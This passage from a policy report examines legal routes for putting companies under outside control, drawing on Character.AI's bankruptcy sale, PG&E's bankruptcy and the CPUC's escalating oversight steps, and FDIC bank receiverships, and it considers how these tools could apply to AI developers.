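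In November, 42 attorneys general asked the judge to reject the proposed sale to Smirks and Pangs, or at least to exclude children's conversations from it. According to the company's statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the final terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Even with this exclusion, the cash price more than doubled at the auction. But the exclusion protects children only if the company knows which users are under 18. The states say the company did not properly check ages from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded many children as adults.

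In its statement, the company describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards but does not list any of the other safeguards as a condition of the sale.

### What a state can enforce during bankruptcy

A state can obtain and enforce an injunction against the company, and establish that it owes a penalty, under the police-power exception to the automatic stay in section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code. The state generally cannot collect the penalty from the company's property while the stay lasts.

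Two decisions of the federal appeals court that covers Delaware set out this division. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental injunction against a bankrupt coal-mining company, even though obeying it would use up money that creditors wanted. The state was trying to prevent future harm, and the cost of compliance did not make its order an attempt to collect a debt. In *Mystic Tank Lines* (2008), the court said that the exception lets a state establish what a company owes it but not collect the money.

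Suppose Kentucky won a $10 million penalty and an injunction requiring age checks that cost $3 million. The company would have to pay for the age checks right away if it wanted to keep operating. Kentucky would have to claim the $10 million alongside other creditors, and if they all received 50 cents on the dollar, it would get $5 million. The other creditors would indirectly pay for the age checks, because the $3 million would no longer be available to them.

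Some orders are harder to classify because they require a company to spend money on fixing something. In *Torwico* (1993), the appeals court held that a duty to clean up a continuing environmental hazard was not a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court had held that a cleanup duty was such a debt, but on different facts. Ohio had already put a receiver in charge of the polluted site, so its former operator could no longer clean it up himself, and the state could only get money from him.

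*Kovacs* shows a risk of putting an outsider in charge of an AI developer. If the state takes the models away from the people who made them unsafe, those people may be able to argue that their only remaining duty is to pay. But the Court did not excuse whoever controlled the site from obeying environmental law, and an outside trustee holding a dangerous model would be in the same position.

Character.AI acknowledged the police-power exception in one of its first requests to the court, a proposed order that confirmed the stay but kept the exception for governments. The order did not specify whether the Kentucky and Pennsylvania cases could go ahead in full. Under *Penn Terra*, both states have a good argument for pursuing their injunctions, but an injunction against Character Technologies will do little once somebody else owns the chatbots.

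### Whether safety duties bind the buyer

Section 363(f) allows a company to sell assets "free and clear" of many old claims, which makes buyers willing to pay more. In 2003, the federal appeals court for Delaware held that the sale of Trans World Airlines' (TWA) assets to American Airlines could cut off discrimination claims by TWA's employees. A buyer is still liable for its own conduct after the sale. In a 2016 case about the sale of General Motors, a federal appeals court in New York distinguished claims about such conduct from claims inherited from the old company.

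So if Smirks and Pangs let a character pose as a psychiatrist next year, the sale would not stop Pennsylvania from acting against the buyer under the same law it used against Character.AI. But the state might have to start a new case, which could take months. Kentucky's lawsuit had been pending for nine months when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

A court order against the old company may not bind the buyer. Injunctions do not automatically follow software to a new owner, according to the National Law Review. Whether one applies depends on its wording, the governing law, and the buyer's conduct and connection to the old company. Kentucky has asked for an injunction that would cover the company's successors, but the court may not be able to grant it.

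Voluntary safeguards are the weakest. In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations, at least when it correctly identified their age. The attorneys general pointed out that a buyer could reverse this at any time. A new owner can do so to attract more users unless a law, a contract or a court order requires the restriction.

Disney is in a different position from the buyer of the app because it plans to use the technology in its own products. It asked for an order declaring that it is not a continuation of Character.AI and blocking certain claims against it, including claims by regulators, and it made an acceptable order a condition of completing the deal. Such an order could reasonably protect Disney from suits over what Character.AI's chatbots told children in 2024, but it should not protect Disney if a new Disney chatbot tells children the same things.

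The best opportunity to impose specific safeguards on a buyer is before the judge approves the sale. The states can object, and a buyer that wants quick approval may accept conditions that the judge can later enforce. This gives regulators some influence over the new owner without giving them control. But a buyer facing more expensive safeguards will usually offer less, and the creditors will bear the difference. If the conditions drive away every buyer, the app will close. Character.AI had said that it would wind down the app if nobody wanted to keep operating it, which might have been the safest result for its users.

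### What an AI company can transfer

In bankruptcy, a company's property and legal rights form its estate. What the estate contains is usually fairly clear. However, Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that an AI company may own some of its code and data but rely on other people's models, datasets and computers.

Character.AI's contract with Smirks and Pangs listed models and their parameters, the apps, training datasets, user accounts, chats, and records of what users and parents had agreed to, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The list suggests that the company had at least some models of its own to sell, although BetaKit described it as completely reliant on models it paid to use.

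Disney's license covers tools for training and running models, moderating content and managing characters, but not the finished models or user data. Exame's *Character.AI vai a leilão com oferta de US$ 10 milhões* (2026) reports that Disney would also receive certain rights connected with claims the company might have against the staff it hired.

| Asset | Can the company transfer it without another party's consent? |
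|---|---|
| Models, code and brands that it owns | Yes, with the judge's approval |
| User accounts and chats | Depends on its privacy policy, privacy law and what users agreed to |
| Non-exclusive licenses to other people's technology or data | Often not |
| Cloud computing contracts | Usually, if the buyer can perform them and someone pays any arrears |
| Employees | No, because each person can refuse |

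If a model contains licensed technology, the owner of that technology may object to a sale. Copyright also may not protect code or text that an AI system generated without enough human authorship, which can reduce what a buyer will pay.

The rule on licenses could cause problems even if nobody wants to sell the company. Bankruptcy law normally lets a company keep a useful contract or transfer it to a buyer, even if the contract forbids transfers. Section 365(c) makes an exception when non-bankruptcy law lets the other party refuse a new partner, and courts have applied this to non-exclusive licenses of intellectual property. Federal courts covering Delaware and California don't even let a bankrupt company keep such a license for itself without the owner's consent.

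New York's federal bankruptcy court has taken another approach, under which existing managers can keep the license but a trustee can't. Replacing the managers there could make the company lose technology it needs to operate. A law that puts an outside trustee in charge of an AI developer would need to address this, for example by stating that the appointment alone does not end any license or cloud contract.

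### Why a rich developer could avoid this

Character.AI's managers went to court because the company was running out of cash. Its two sales raised $44.7 million, about 0.04 percent of the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November. A developer with that much money could settle with every family and pay the states' penalties without changing its board.

Character.AI's chatbots allegedly hurt people one at a time, so families could sue and states could investigate while the company was still operating. The catastrophic risks covered by the AI safety laws may not produce such early victims, so a developer could become more dangerous for years without facing a damages claim.

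Auctioning a frontier developer would also be much riskier. Smirks and Pangs became the opening bidder one day after it was created, and the dispute over its identity mostly concerned privacy and the fairness of the sale. A court selling one of the most capable AI models would need to know whether the buyer could keep it secure and operate it safely, and section 363 sets no test for either.

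## PG&E: bankruptcy and a regulator's path to receivership

Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) supplies gas or electricity to about 16 million people in California, so the state could not let it close after its equipment started a series of deadly wildfires. Closing Character.AI, by contrast, would have had little effect on anyone but its users, staff and creditors. California had to change how PG&E behaved without interrupting service. It eventually adopted a procedure that begins with a corrective plan and can end with a court-appointed receiver running the company. None of the steps requires PG&E to be insolvent.

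PG&E has private shareholders, but it needs a license from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also sets its prices and enforces safety rules. The CPUC's *Decision Approving Reorganization Plan* (2020) describes the company's recent safety performance as ranging "from dismal to abysmal". A gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno killed eight people in 2010, and four wildfires between 2015 and 2018 killed another 103, 86 of them in the 2018 Camp Fire.

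PG&E filed for Chapter 11 on January 29, 2019, facing up to $30 billion in potential wildfire claims, according to Utility Dive. It was not clearly insolvent. A federal appeals court later treated it as solvent when deciding how much interest it owed some suppliers, and its shares never lost all their value. But unlike LTL, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, PG&E had no rich parent that could pay the claims. The court never appointed a trustee, so PG&E remained a debtor in possession throughout the case.

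### The contest over the plan

At first only PG&E could propose a reorganization plan, and Judge Dennis Montali extended this exclusive right until late September 2019. Two groups of creditors asked him to end it early: bondholders, including the investment firms Elliott and Pimco, and insurers that had paid policyholders for fire damage and wanted the money back from PG&E. The CPUC and the governor's office also favored allowing competing plans.

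In August, Montali (2019) refused both requests in *Memorandum Decision Regarding Motions to Terminate Exclusivity*. He found the two groups' proposals credible, and he had let rivals compete in PG&E's previous bankruptcy. But he thought a fight over who would own the company would delay payments to the fire victims, who had never chosen to become its creditors. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the company had also just outlined its own plan, which would protect the value of its shares.

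The bondholders overcame this objection by joining with the fire victims' official committee. On October 9 Montali let them file a joint plan alongside the company's. He did so because the committee supported it, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judge Opens Door to PG&E Wildfire Victims, Noteholders Filing Rival Reorganization Plan*. In August he had refused to allow competing plans so that victims would be paid sooner, but now the victims' own representatives were asking for one. He allowed only these two plans. A bankruptcy lawyer told POWER that the biggest difference between them seemed to be the amount for wildfire claims.

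The next morning PG&E's shares fell 31 percent, to $7.55, because investors feared that the rival plan would leave them with nothing, according to Bloomberg News' *PG&E plunges on fear of total wipeout by rival bankruptcy plan* (2019). The company told Courthouse News that the plan would "unjustly enrich" hedge funds that wanted to acquire it.

PG&E then settled with its opponents one group at a time. In December it offered individual victims a trust worth $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in shares, and their committee switched sides. Montali approved that settlement on December 17, along with an $11 billion deal for the insurers. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes him as saying he hadn't heard "a single person say it's a bad settlement". The bondholders held out until January 22, 2020, when they dropped their plan in return for new terms on their bonds. By then they had lost a dispute over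 interest that was worth about $550 million to the company, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Bankruptcy Court Rules Against PG&E Bondholders in Interest-Rate Fight*.

The rival plan probably helped the victims, since PG&E changed its offer within ten weeks of losing exclusivity. But PG&E was also under pressure from a trial over the 2017 Tubbs Fire, which Montali had allowed, and from a separate proceeding that would have estimated the total wildfire claims. Either could have gone badly for PG&E or for the victims.

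The contest did less for safety. The bondholders, who were wealthy critics of PG&E's management, had submitted testimony to the CPUC on non-financial issues. But the settlement over their bonds required them to leave the CPUC's safety review of the plan and ask to withdraw their filings. The CPUC let them leave but kept the filings.

### What the June 2020 deadline changed

The state could also influence the plan through AB 1054, a law it passed in July 2019. The law created a fund of about $21 billion to help cover the costs of future wildfires, with utility customers and shareholders contributing roughly equal amounts. PG&E could join only if it resolved its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, and the CPUC found its plan and governance acceptable in light of its safety history. The CPUC also had to confirm that the plan would not, on average, cost customers more.

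Without the fund, one bad fire season could have put PG&E back in bankruptcy. Delay was therefore expensive for anyone who expected to own its shares, which under the settlement included the victims. The deadline also gave the state more influence than bankruptcy law alone would have, because PG&E now needed approval from both the judge and its safety regulator.

Governor Gavin Newsom used this influence. In December he objected that the plan as a whole did not meet AB 1054's requirements, though his lawyer told Montali that he considered the victims' settlement fair. He wanted the option of taking over PG&E if it got into trouble again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California proposes a path to stripping PG&E of its license* (2020). In March 2020 the company won his support by promising not to raise customers' bills to pay the fire claims and agreeing to start a sale process if the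 court had not confirmed a plan by June 30. Shareholders who might have held out for better terms now risked losing the company in a sale.

The deadline also limited the CPUC, which acknowledged that its schedule did not allow an in-depth discussion of every detail. William Abrams, a survivor of the Tubbs Fire, argued that the commission should take as long as it needed. San Francisco recommended rejecting the plan or attaching conditions to it. On May 28, 2020, the CPUC approved the plan on the condition that PG&E appoint a chief risk officer and a separate chief safety officer, reorganize itself into regions, and accept an independent safety monitor.

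### Who received what

Montali confirmed the plan in June 2020. SFBay's *Judge approves PG&E bankruptcy exit plan with $25 billion payout* (2020) put the plan's total at $58 billion, including $25.5 billion for wildfire losses.

| Group | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Individual fire victims | A trust worth $13.5 billion, about half of it in PG&E shares |
| Insurers | $11 billion |
| State and local agencies | $1 billion |
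| Bondholders in the January settlement | $11.85 billion of refinanced debt, at lower average interest |
| Existing shareholders | Kept their shares, but owned a smaller part of the company |

The existing shareholders' stake shrank because PG&E planned to raise $9 billion by issuing new shares, in addition to those it gave the victims' trust. They still did much better than under the outcome they had feared in October. The absolute priority rule could have blocked the shareholders' recovery if the victims had rejected the plan, but more than 85 percent of the victims who voted accepted it, according to Courthouse News.

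PG&E's *Company on Track to Participate in New State Wildfire Fund* valued the trust's shares at about $6.75 billion under an agreed formula, but cautioned that they could be worth more or less. If the trust sold them for 20 percent less than the formula assumed, the victims would lose $1.35 billion and their settlement would be worth $12.15 billion. The insurers took cash, which avoided this risk. The Tort Claimants Committee (TCC), which represented the victims, had switched to PG&E's side but still complained about the details. Its *TCC Objection to the Plan* argued that the shares had to be worth the full $6.75 billion, and that PG&E had removed hundreds of millions of dollars in legal claims it had promised to the trust.

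Paying victims in shares also gave them a stake in PG&E's financial success. They would recover more if PG&E avoided fires, but also if regulators let it charge higher prices or spend less on maintenance. They had little practical choice, because rejecting the plan would have delayed their money and put PG&E's access to the fund at risk.

### The commission's six steps

The most important condition in the CPUC's approval was a procedure for dealing with PG&E if it failed again. CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out six steps:

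1. **Enhanced reporting.** PG&E enters this step if it has no approved wildfire plan, misses safety targets, makes too little progress on safety investments, or breaks the conditions of its exit from bankruptcy. It has 20 days to submit a corrective plan, and CPUC staff monitor the results.
2. **Oversight of management and operations.** The triggers are failing to carry out the first corrective plan, missing reliability targets, hiding a systemic safety problem, or an incident that destroys at least 1,000 homes or commercial buildings and appears to result from rule-breaking or imprudent management. The CPUC carries out more inspections and audits, and the chief risk officer and a member of the board's safety committee must report to it in person every quarter.
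3. **Independent monitor.** PG&E reaches this step if the second plan fails or it loses its state safety certificate. The monitor helps write a new plan, and PG&E must follow the version that the monitor approves.
4. **Chief restructuring officer.** The triggers include failure of the monitor's plan, a long period of poor safety performance, three years without a safety certificate, and a formal finding of gross negligence or repeated violations that threaten the public. Destroying 1,000 buildings through willful misconduct or repeated serious violations also counts. PG&E must hire an officer from a list prepared by a third party. The officer directs the corrective plan and has every power that California law lets a board delegate to an executive.
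5. **Receiver.** If PG&E does not carry out the officer's plan on time, the CPUC can ask a state court for a receiver. The receiver would run the business in the public interest but could not sell it, its assets or its shares.
6. **License review.** This follows if a court refuses to appoint a receiver, if the receiver decides after at least nine months that staying on will not restore safe service, or if PG&E has not fixed the problem after 18 months and more time seems unlikely to help. The CPUC can add conditions to PG&E's license or revoke it.

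The monitor in the third step has more power than an ordinary monitor because PG&E must carry out the plan the monitor approves. The restructuring officer is closer to an outside trustee, but the board remains in place, and only a receiver would take over the whole business.

PG&E would normally go through the steps in order, but the CPUC can skip ahead when a later trigger occurs. A disaster caused by willful misconduct could take the company straight to a restructuring officer. Under this process, a receiver could be appointed only after PG&E failed to carry out the officer's plan. By then a judge would have a written record of milder measures that had not worked. At Rikers Island, collecting similar evidence took almost ten years.

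The CPUC can end any of the first four steps once PG&E has completed its corrective plan, or move the company back to an earlier step. It can ask a court to end a receivership once PG&E has fixed the problems that led to it and complied with its safety targets for 18 months. Control would then return to the company, which its shareholders would still own.

PG&E also promised not to dispute the state's authority to request a Chapter 11 trustee if the company went bankrupt again. An AI safety regulator might have to argue that it has this authority, so the promise would be worth copying in any settlement with a developer.

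### Arguments over the thresholds

The victims' committee and the Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the CPUC, thought the threshold of 1,000 destroyed buildings was far too high. The office pointed out that PG&E could destroy 999 a year without reaching it. The CPUC kept the threshold, replying that it could still investigate and fine the company over smaller fires. That answer is reasonable on penalties, but it doesn't explain why a fire that destroys 900 buildings because of poor management should not lead directly to closer oversight.

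PG&E wanted at least 12 months between the later steps, arguing that investors would otherwise expect rapid escalation and charge the company more to borrow. The CPUC refused, noting that PG&E faced extra scrutiny only because of its own record. It also argued that published steps gave investors more certainty than before, since the commission could already open a case to revoke the license at any time. It did make one change PG&E wanted, requiring a vote of the commissioners for certain moves to higher steps instead of letting the executive director decide alone.

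The CPUC had revoked the licenses of 149 telephone companies in 2010 and 2012, but San Francisco pointed out that revoking PG&E's would leave much of California without an electricity supplier unless another was ready. The city wanted the commission to start looking for alternatives well before it reached the final step.

### A company waiting to take over

A month later, the California Legislature passed an alternative, *The Golden State Energy Act* (2020), usually called SB 350. It allows the governor to create a nonprofit, Golden State Energy, to own and run PG&E's system. The governor and legislative leaders would appoint its first nine directors, and customers would later elect six of the nine.

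SB 350 also strengthened the fifth step. Until then, state utility law let the CPUC ask for a receiver only for water and sewer companies. The new law lets it request one for PG&E under the 2020 process without showing that the company is insolvent.

Golden State Energy can force PG&E to sell only if the CPUC decides through the 2020 process that it should revoke the company's license. Golden State Energy could take possession after depositing what a court considered probable compensation, and it could borrow to pay for the purchase. Shareholders would lose the company but keep a right to its value. Senators who opposed the bill worried that taxpayers would end up liable, according to the Daily Journal's *Bill to allow state takeover of PG&E heads to Senate floor* (2020). The law partly addresses this concern by making Golden State Energy responsible for the debt, rather than the state's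 general budget.

Even supporters of the law hoped the state would never use it. Senator Jerry Hill, who wrote it, said so at a hearing, Utility Dive reported. IBEW Local 1245, the union that represents PG&E's workers, supported the pressure the law would put on management, but said in *Just the Facts* (2020) that its "most urgent desire" was for the law never to take effect.

### The only use so far

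The CPUC began looking into PG&E's performance in November 2020, less than five months after the company left bankruptcy. Utility Dive (2020) reported that the commission's president, Marybel Batjer, cited an apparent pattern of problems with tree clearance and equipment. On April 15, 2021, the commissioners voted to place PG&E in the first step.

PG&E had not given enough priority to clearing trees around its most dangerous power lines. Crews had left much of the mileage on its 20 highest-risk circuits untouched, according to Insurance Journal's *California Toughens PG&E Wildfire Safety Oversight* (2021). The company submitted a corrective plan in May and then reported every 90 days.

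In July 2021 a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, the second-largest in California's history. The following month Batjer opened an inquiry into whether to move the company to a higher step, but the CPUC kept it at the first. According to the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*, the commission released PG&E on December 1, 2022, after nearly 20 months at that step, because the company had completed the required corrections.

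The commission credits the process with improving tree clearance. This is plausible because the problem was specific and inspectors could easily see which lines the crews had worked on. But the episode provides little evidence about whether the CPUC would put an outsider in charge of PG&E, because the company never reached even the second step.

Customer advocates had doubts from the start. On the day of the April vote, the commission dropped a separate proposal to ratify a safety certificate that PG&E had received in January, which left the certificate in force. The advocates complained that they could not challenge it in court without a vote, Utility Dive reported. Losing the certificate would trigger the appointment of a monitor. *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022) reports that PG&E received another one in 2022 because it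 met the statutory requirements. If a company can qualify despite serious shortfalls, losing the certificate is a weak trigger.

### Five years of criminal probation

A criminal court had been trying to reform PG&E since before the bankruptcy. A jury convicted the company of six felonies after the San Bruno explosion, and in January 2017 it began five years of probation with a court-appointed monitor. Judge William Alsup supervised the probation and wrote in the U.S. District Court's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022) that he "must acknowledge failure." By his count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires during those five years, destroying 23,956 structures and killing 113 people.

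Most of these deaths happened before the reorganization, so they are not evidence against the CPUC's process. They are stronger evidence against relying on a monitor and a judge while managers keep making the daily decisions.

Alsup's account of power shutoffs shows why. After the 2017 fires, he proposed ordering PG&E to turn off lines near dangerous trees before windstorms. The company objected that its customers depended on the electricity, and he reluctantly dropped the proposal. PG&E later adopted a shutoff program voluntarily. During the severe windstorms of 2019, none of its distribution lines, which deliver power to local customers, started a fire, although a larger transmission line caused the Kincade Fire. Customers complained about the outages, so the company changed its criteria to cut power less readily. In 2020 a tree fell on a distribution line that was still on, starting the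 Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

A receiver could have kept the stricter criteria but would have faced the same complaints. Frequent shutoffs are also dangerous, for example to people who rely on medical equipment at home. The receiver would still have had to balance these risks, but without the same interest in selling electricity.

On the day the Dixie Fire was discovered, PG&E knew at dawn that two of the three customers on a ten-mile line had lost power, and that a fallen tree was a possible cause. The third customer had a backup battery, so turning off the line would have inconvenienced nobody. PG&E left it on until a worker reached the site at 4:40 p.m. and found a fire. The company then introduced settings that cut power faster when sensors detect a problem. Alsup believed these settings would have prevented the fire.

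The probation led to some improvements. Alsup made PG&E hire at least 30 tree inspectors of its own instead of relying entirely on contractors, and later regretted not requiring more. But he estimated the company was still at least seven years from catching up on dangerous trees. He also suggested splitting it into separate utilities so one could concentrate on the areas with the greatest fire risk.

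PG&E's probation ended in January 2022 without any finding that the company was safe. Under the leading precedent, five years appeared to be the maximum, and federal prosecutors declined Alsup's invitation to seek an extension, according to ABC10. Two months before the probation ended, the court-appointed monitor had raised concerns about the company's fire prevention, KQED reported in *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*. The CPUC's process is better in this respect because PG&E can leave a step only when the commission finds that it has made the required corrections.

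### Whether the state went far enough

When the CPUC approved the bankruptcy plan, it said its conditions were meant to produce "a fundamentally changed company". In 2021, PG&E defended its progress in a statement saying it had cleared trees along more than 4,300 miles of lines in high-risk areas over two years. That total did not address the CPUC's complaint about the order in which the crews worked. An AI developer could similarly report thousands of hours of safety testing without having properly tested its most dangerous model.

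Alsup also thought PG&E prioritized keeping the power on over safety. The settlement had resolved who owed what, but he wrote that almost all survivors of the fires were still waiting for compensation 18 months after the plan took effect.

Others believe the problem is private ownership. A City of Berkeley (2025) council paper blames PG&E's failures partly on a system that puts shareholders' profits first, and treats SB 350 as an early step toward replacing the company. The California Legislature's *SB 332* proposed a study of turning the state's private electric utilities into public, nonprofit or customer-owned ones. Public ownership would remove the pressure to earn profits for shareholders, but the new owner would inherit the same power lines and backlog of tree work, and customers would probably still have to pay for the work.

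## Government takeover of US banks and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

US bank regulators can take over a bank without a judge's approval, which California would need to put an outsider in charge of PG&E. Regulators can act even when the bank is solvent, and the bank can go to court only afterwards. In 2008, regulators used a similar power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that back most American mortgages, and the government still controls both.

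The outsider is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that repays depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, if their bank fails. It can serve as conservator or receiver, but only a receiver can liquidate the bank.

### Taking a bank without going to court

Who makes the appointment depends on who chartered the bank. The Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and can appoint a conservator "without prior notice or hearings" under *12 USC 203*. State regulators can close the banks they charter and offer the FDIC the job of receiver. The FDIC can also appoint itself, after consulting the bank's other regulators, if a takeover is necessary to reduce losses to its insurance fund.

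A national bank has 20 days to sue to remove a conservator. If the FDIC appointed itself, the bank has 30 days, and the court must either dismiss the case or order the FDIC to leave, according to the U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds*. Judges generally ask only whether the regulator acted arbitrarily. By the time a bank wins, the FDIC may already have sold most of the bank's business.

Regulators take over a bank before holding a hearing because depositors can withdraw their money at any time, and would empty the bank if a hearing on closing it were announced first. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), a case about a California savings and loan association, the Supreme Court accepted a hearing held after the takeover, calling banking one of the "most closely supervised of public callings".

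Directors have less reason to resist a takeover because shareholders and creditors cannot hold them liable for consenting to one in good faith.

### Thirteen grounds for a takeover

Section 1821(c)(5) of title 12 lists 13 grounds for appointing a conservator or receiver. Only one of them strictly requires a bank to owe more than it owns.

| Type of ground | What the regulator must find |
|---|---|
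| Financial weakness | Assets are less than obligations |
| | The bank will probably be unable to pay its depositors or other obligations |
| | Losses will use up nearly all its capital, with no reasonable prospect of recovery without federal help |
| | The bank is undercapitalized and has no realistic way to recover, or has failed to raise capital or to produce or carry out an acceptable plan |
| | The bank is critically undercapitalized or otherwise has far too little capital |
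| Conduct with financial consequences | Lawbreaking or unsafe practices have dissipated substantial assets or earnings |
| | Lawbreaking or unsafe practices are likely to cause insolvency, weaken the bank, or seriously harm its depositors or the insurance fund |
| No insolvency or loss required | The bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition |
| | It willfully violated a final cease-and-desist order |
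| | It hid records or assets, or refused an inspection |
| | Its board or shareholders consented |
| | It lost its deposit insurance |
| | A court found it guilty of certain money-laundering offenses |

Taking over a bank for violating a cease-and-desist order works like the contempt proceedings over Rikers Island, except that no judge has to approve the takeover. A regulator first orders the bank to stop a dangerous practice. The bank can contest the order at a hearing and then in an appeals court. If it loses and willfully disobeys, the regulator can replace its board without showing that the disobedience cost anyone money.

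Refusal to allow inspections is perhaps an even more useful ground for takeover, because it covers a company that hides evidence. A regulator who cannot see a bank's records may be unable to show that the bank is unsafe, but can take it over for refusing to produce them.

"Unsafe" here, however, mainly means dangerous to the bank's own finances, its depositors and the insurance fund. Money laundering is the only ground on the list that directly addresses harm to outsiders, and it requires a criminal conviction. Nearly all takeovers have involved banks in financial trouble.

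### Capital thresholds that force action

Regulators can also be too slow to use their powers. In the 1980s they let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, and many of these made risky loans in the hope of recovering. Taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and paid its debts.

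Banks have to meet several capital ratios. The simplest compares capital with total assets, so for a typical bank with assets of 100, the steps are roughly these:

1. With capital of at least 5, the bank is well capitalized, and with at least 4 it is adequately capitalized.
2. Below 4, it is undercapitalized. It must limit its growth and submit a plan to raise capital.
3. Below 3, it is significantly undercapitalized. The regulator must take stronger measures, which can include ordering a new board election or the dismissal of managers.
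4. At 2 or less, using a stricter definition of capital, it is critically undercapitalized. The regulator must appoint a conservator or receiver within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree that something else would work better.

Credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, face the U.S. Code's same 90-day deadline for a conservator or liquidating agent.

At the last step, the owners of a bank with assets of 100 may still have 2 left on paper. Congress set the threshold above zero because a failing bank's assets are often worth less than its accounts show. If the assets turn out to be worth 95 and the bank owes 98, someone other than the owners has to cover the missing 3.

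The thresholds make it harder for a regulator to postpone an unpleasant decision, but they depend on a bank's capital, which tends to fall late in its decline. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund during the financial crisis. Many failed banks had shown other signs of trouble well before their capital dropped.

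### The receiver's powers and the creditors' minimum

Once appointed, the FDIC automatically acquires the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers, so it can make decisions that would normally require a board resolution or a shareholder vote. A Chapter 11 trustee also runs the company but, unlike the FDIC, has to get its plan approved by a vote of creditors and usually shareholders.

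The FDIC can merge a bank it has taken over with another bank, or transfer its assets and debts without the consent of the other parties to its contracts. A transfer to another existing bank needs approval from that bank's regulator. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a temporary "bridge bank" to keep the business open. A similar power to transfer contracts without consent would solve the problem of non-transferable licenses that can hold up the sale of a bankrupt AI company.

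The FDIC can also cancel contracts it considers burdensome. The other party can claim its direct losses but not the profits it expected to make. If the bank is in a lawsuit, the court must pause the case for up to 45 days at a conservator's request or up to 90 days at a receiver's.

Courts have little power to interfere, because Section 1821(j) stops them from restraining the FDIC as it carries out its job. Creditors must first take their claims to the FDIC as receiver, by a deadline at least 90 days after it publishes a notice. The FDIC has 180 days to decide, and a creditor whose claim it rejects then has 60 days to sue or ask for an administrative review.

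The U.S. Code sets the order of payment. The receiver's expenses come first, followed by deposits, general creditors, subordinated creditors (who agreed to be paid later) and finally shareholders. Secured creditors can collect from the property that backs their loans.

Section 1821(i) entitles each creditor of a failed bank to no more than a liquidation would have paid. Suppose a bank owes 80 to depositors and 20 to general creditors, and its assets would bring 90 in a liquidation after expenses. Depositors are paid first, so they would receive their full 80 and the general creditors would receive the remaining 10. If the FDIC arranges a better deal that protects more depositors, the general creditors still cannot demand more than 10.

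If a bank owed its creditors 100 and its assets sold for 110, the shareholders would get the remaining 10. When a solvent bank is taken over, its owners therefore keep a claim to what is left after creditors are paid, but they lose any say in how much that will be. When the FDIC sells a failed bank's assets, the law requires it to get the best return and keep losses low, which at least partly protects the owners. A receiver required to put public safety first would protect them less.

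### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had assets of about $209 billion at the end of 2022. Most of its customers were technology companies and their investors, and more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The takeover in March 2023 went quickly:

- On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital.
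- On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion and the shares of its parent company, SVB Financial Group, fell 60 percent.
- On Friday, with customers trying to withdraw another $100 billion, California's banking regulator closed SVB for insolvency and inadequate liquidity, meaning a shortage of cash. It appointed the FDIC as receiver.
- On Sunday, federal officials announced that they would protect every depositor.
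- On Monday, SVB reopened as a bridge bank under a new chief executive, Tim Mayopoulos, who had previously run Fannie Mae.
- On March 26, the FDIC agreed to sell most of the bridge bank to First Citizens, a bank based in North Carolina. First Citizens took over $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion.

| Group | Loss |
|---|---|
| Insured depositors | None |
| Uninsured depositors | None, because of Sunday's decision |
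| FDIC insurance fund | About $20 billion by the first estimate |
| Bondholders of the parent company | Much of their money |
| Shareholders of the parent company | Everything, from a stake worth about $16 billion on Wednesday |

Without Sunday's decision, uninsured depositors would have received part of their money quickly and a claim on whatever the receiver collected later. The FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way to resolve a bank. It could protect uninsured depositors only because the Treasury Secretary, on the recommendation of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, found that following that rule would endanger the financial system. The FDIC later charged the cost to other banks, mostly large ones.

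SVB counted as well capitalized until its final week, so the capital thresholds never forced anyone to act. Supervisors had already noticed other problems, and in an April 2023 review the Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. It criticized supervisors for not pushing hard enough to get them fixed. An "unsafe or unsound condition" would have been a legal ground for intervening earlier, when supervisors would have had to defend seizing a profitable bank for poor risk management if its owners challenged them. They did not have to persuade anyone once customers were lining up to withdraw their money.

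The FDIC could take over a bank in a weekend because it had more than the legal power to transfer contracts. It also already had money and experienced staff, and it could sell to other banks that knew how to run the business.

### Living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires each large US bank to write a resolution plan, often called a living will, that explains how to wind the bank down if it fails. The plan describes the bank's main businesses, the connections between its subsidiaries, and the contracts, computer systems and staff that each part needs to keep working. It must normally show how the parent company could go through bankruptcy without a government rescue.

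If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review a bank's plan and jointly decide that it is not credible, and the bank does not fix it, they can require more capital or restrict the bank's growth and activities. After two years they can order the bank to sell parts of its business. These penalties give a bank a financial reason to plan for its own failure, which managers would otherwise prefer not to think about.

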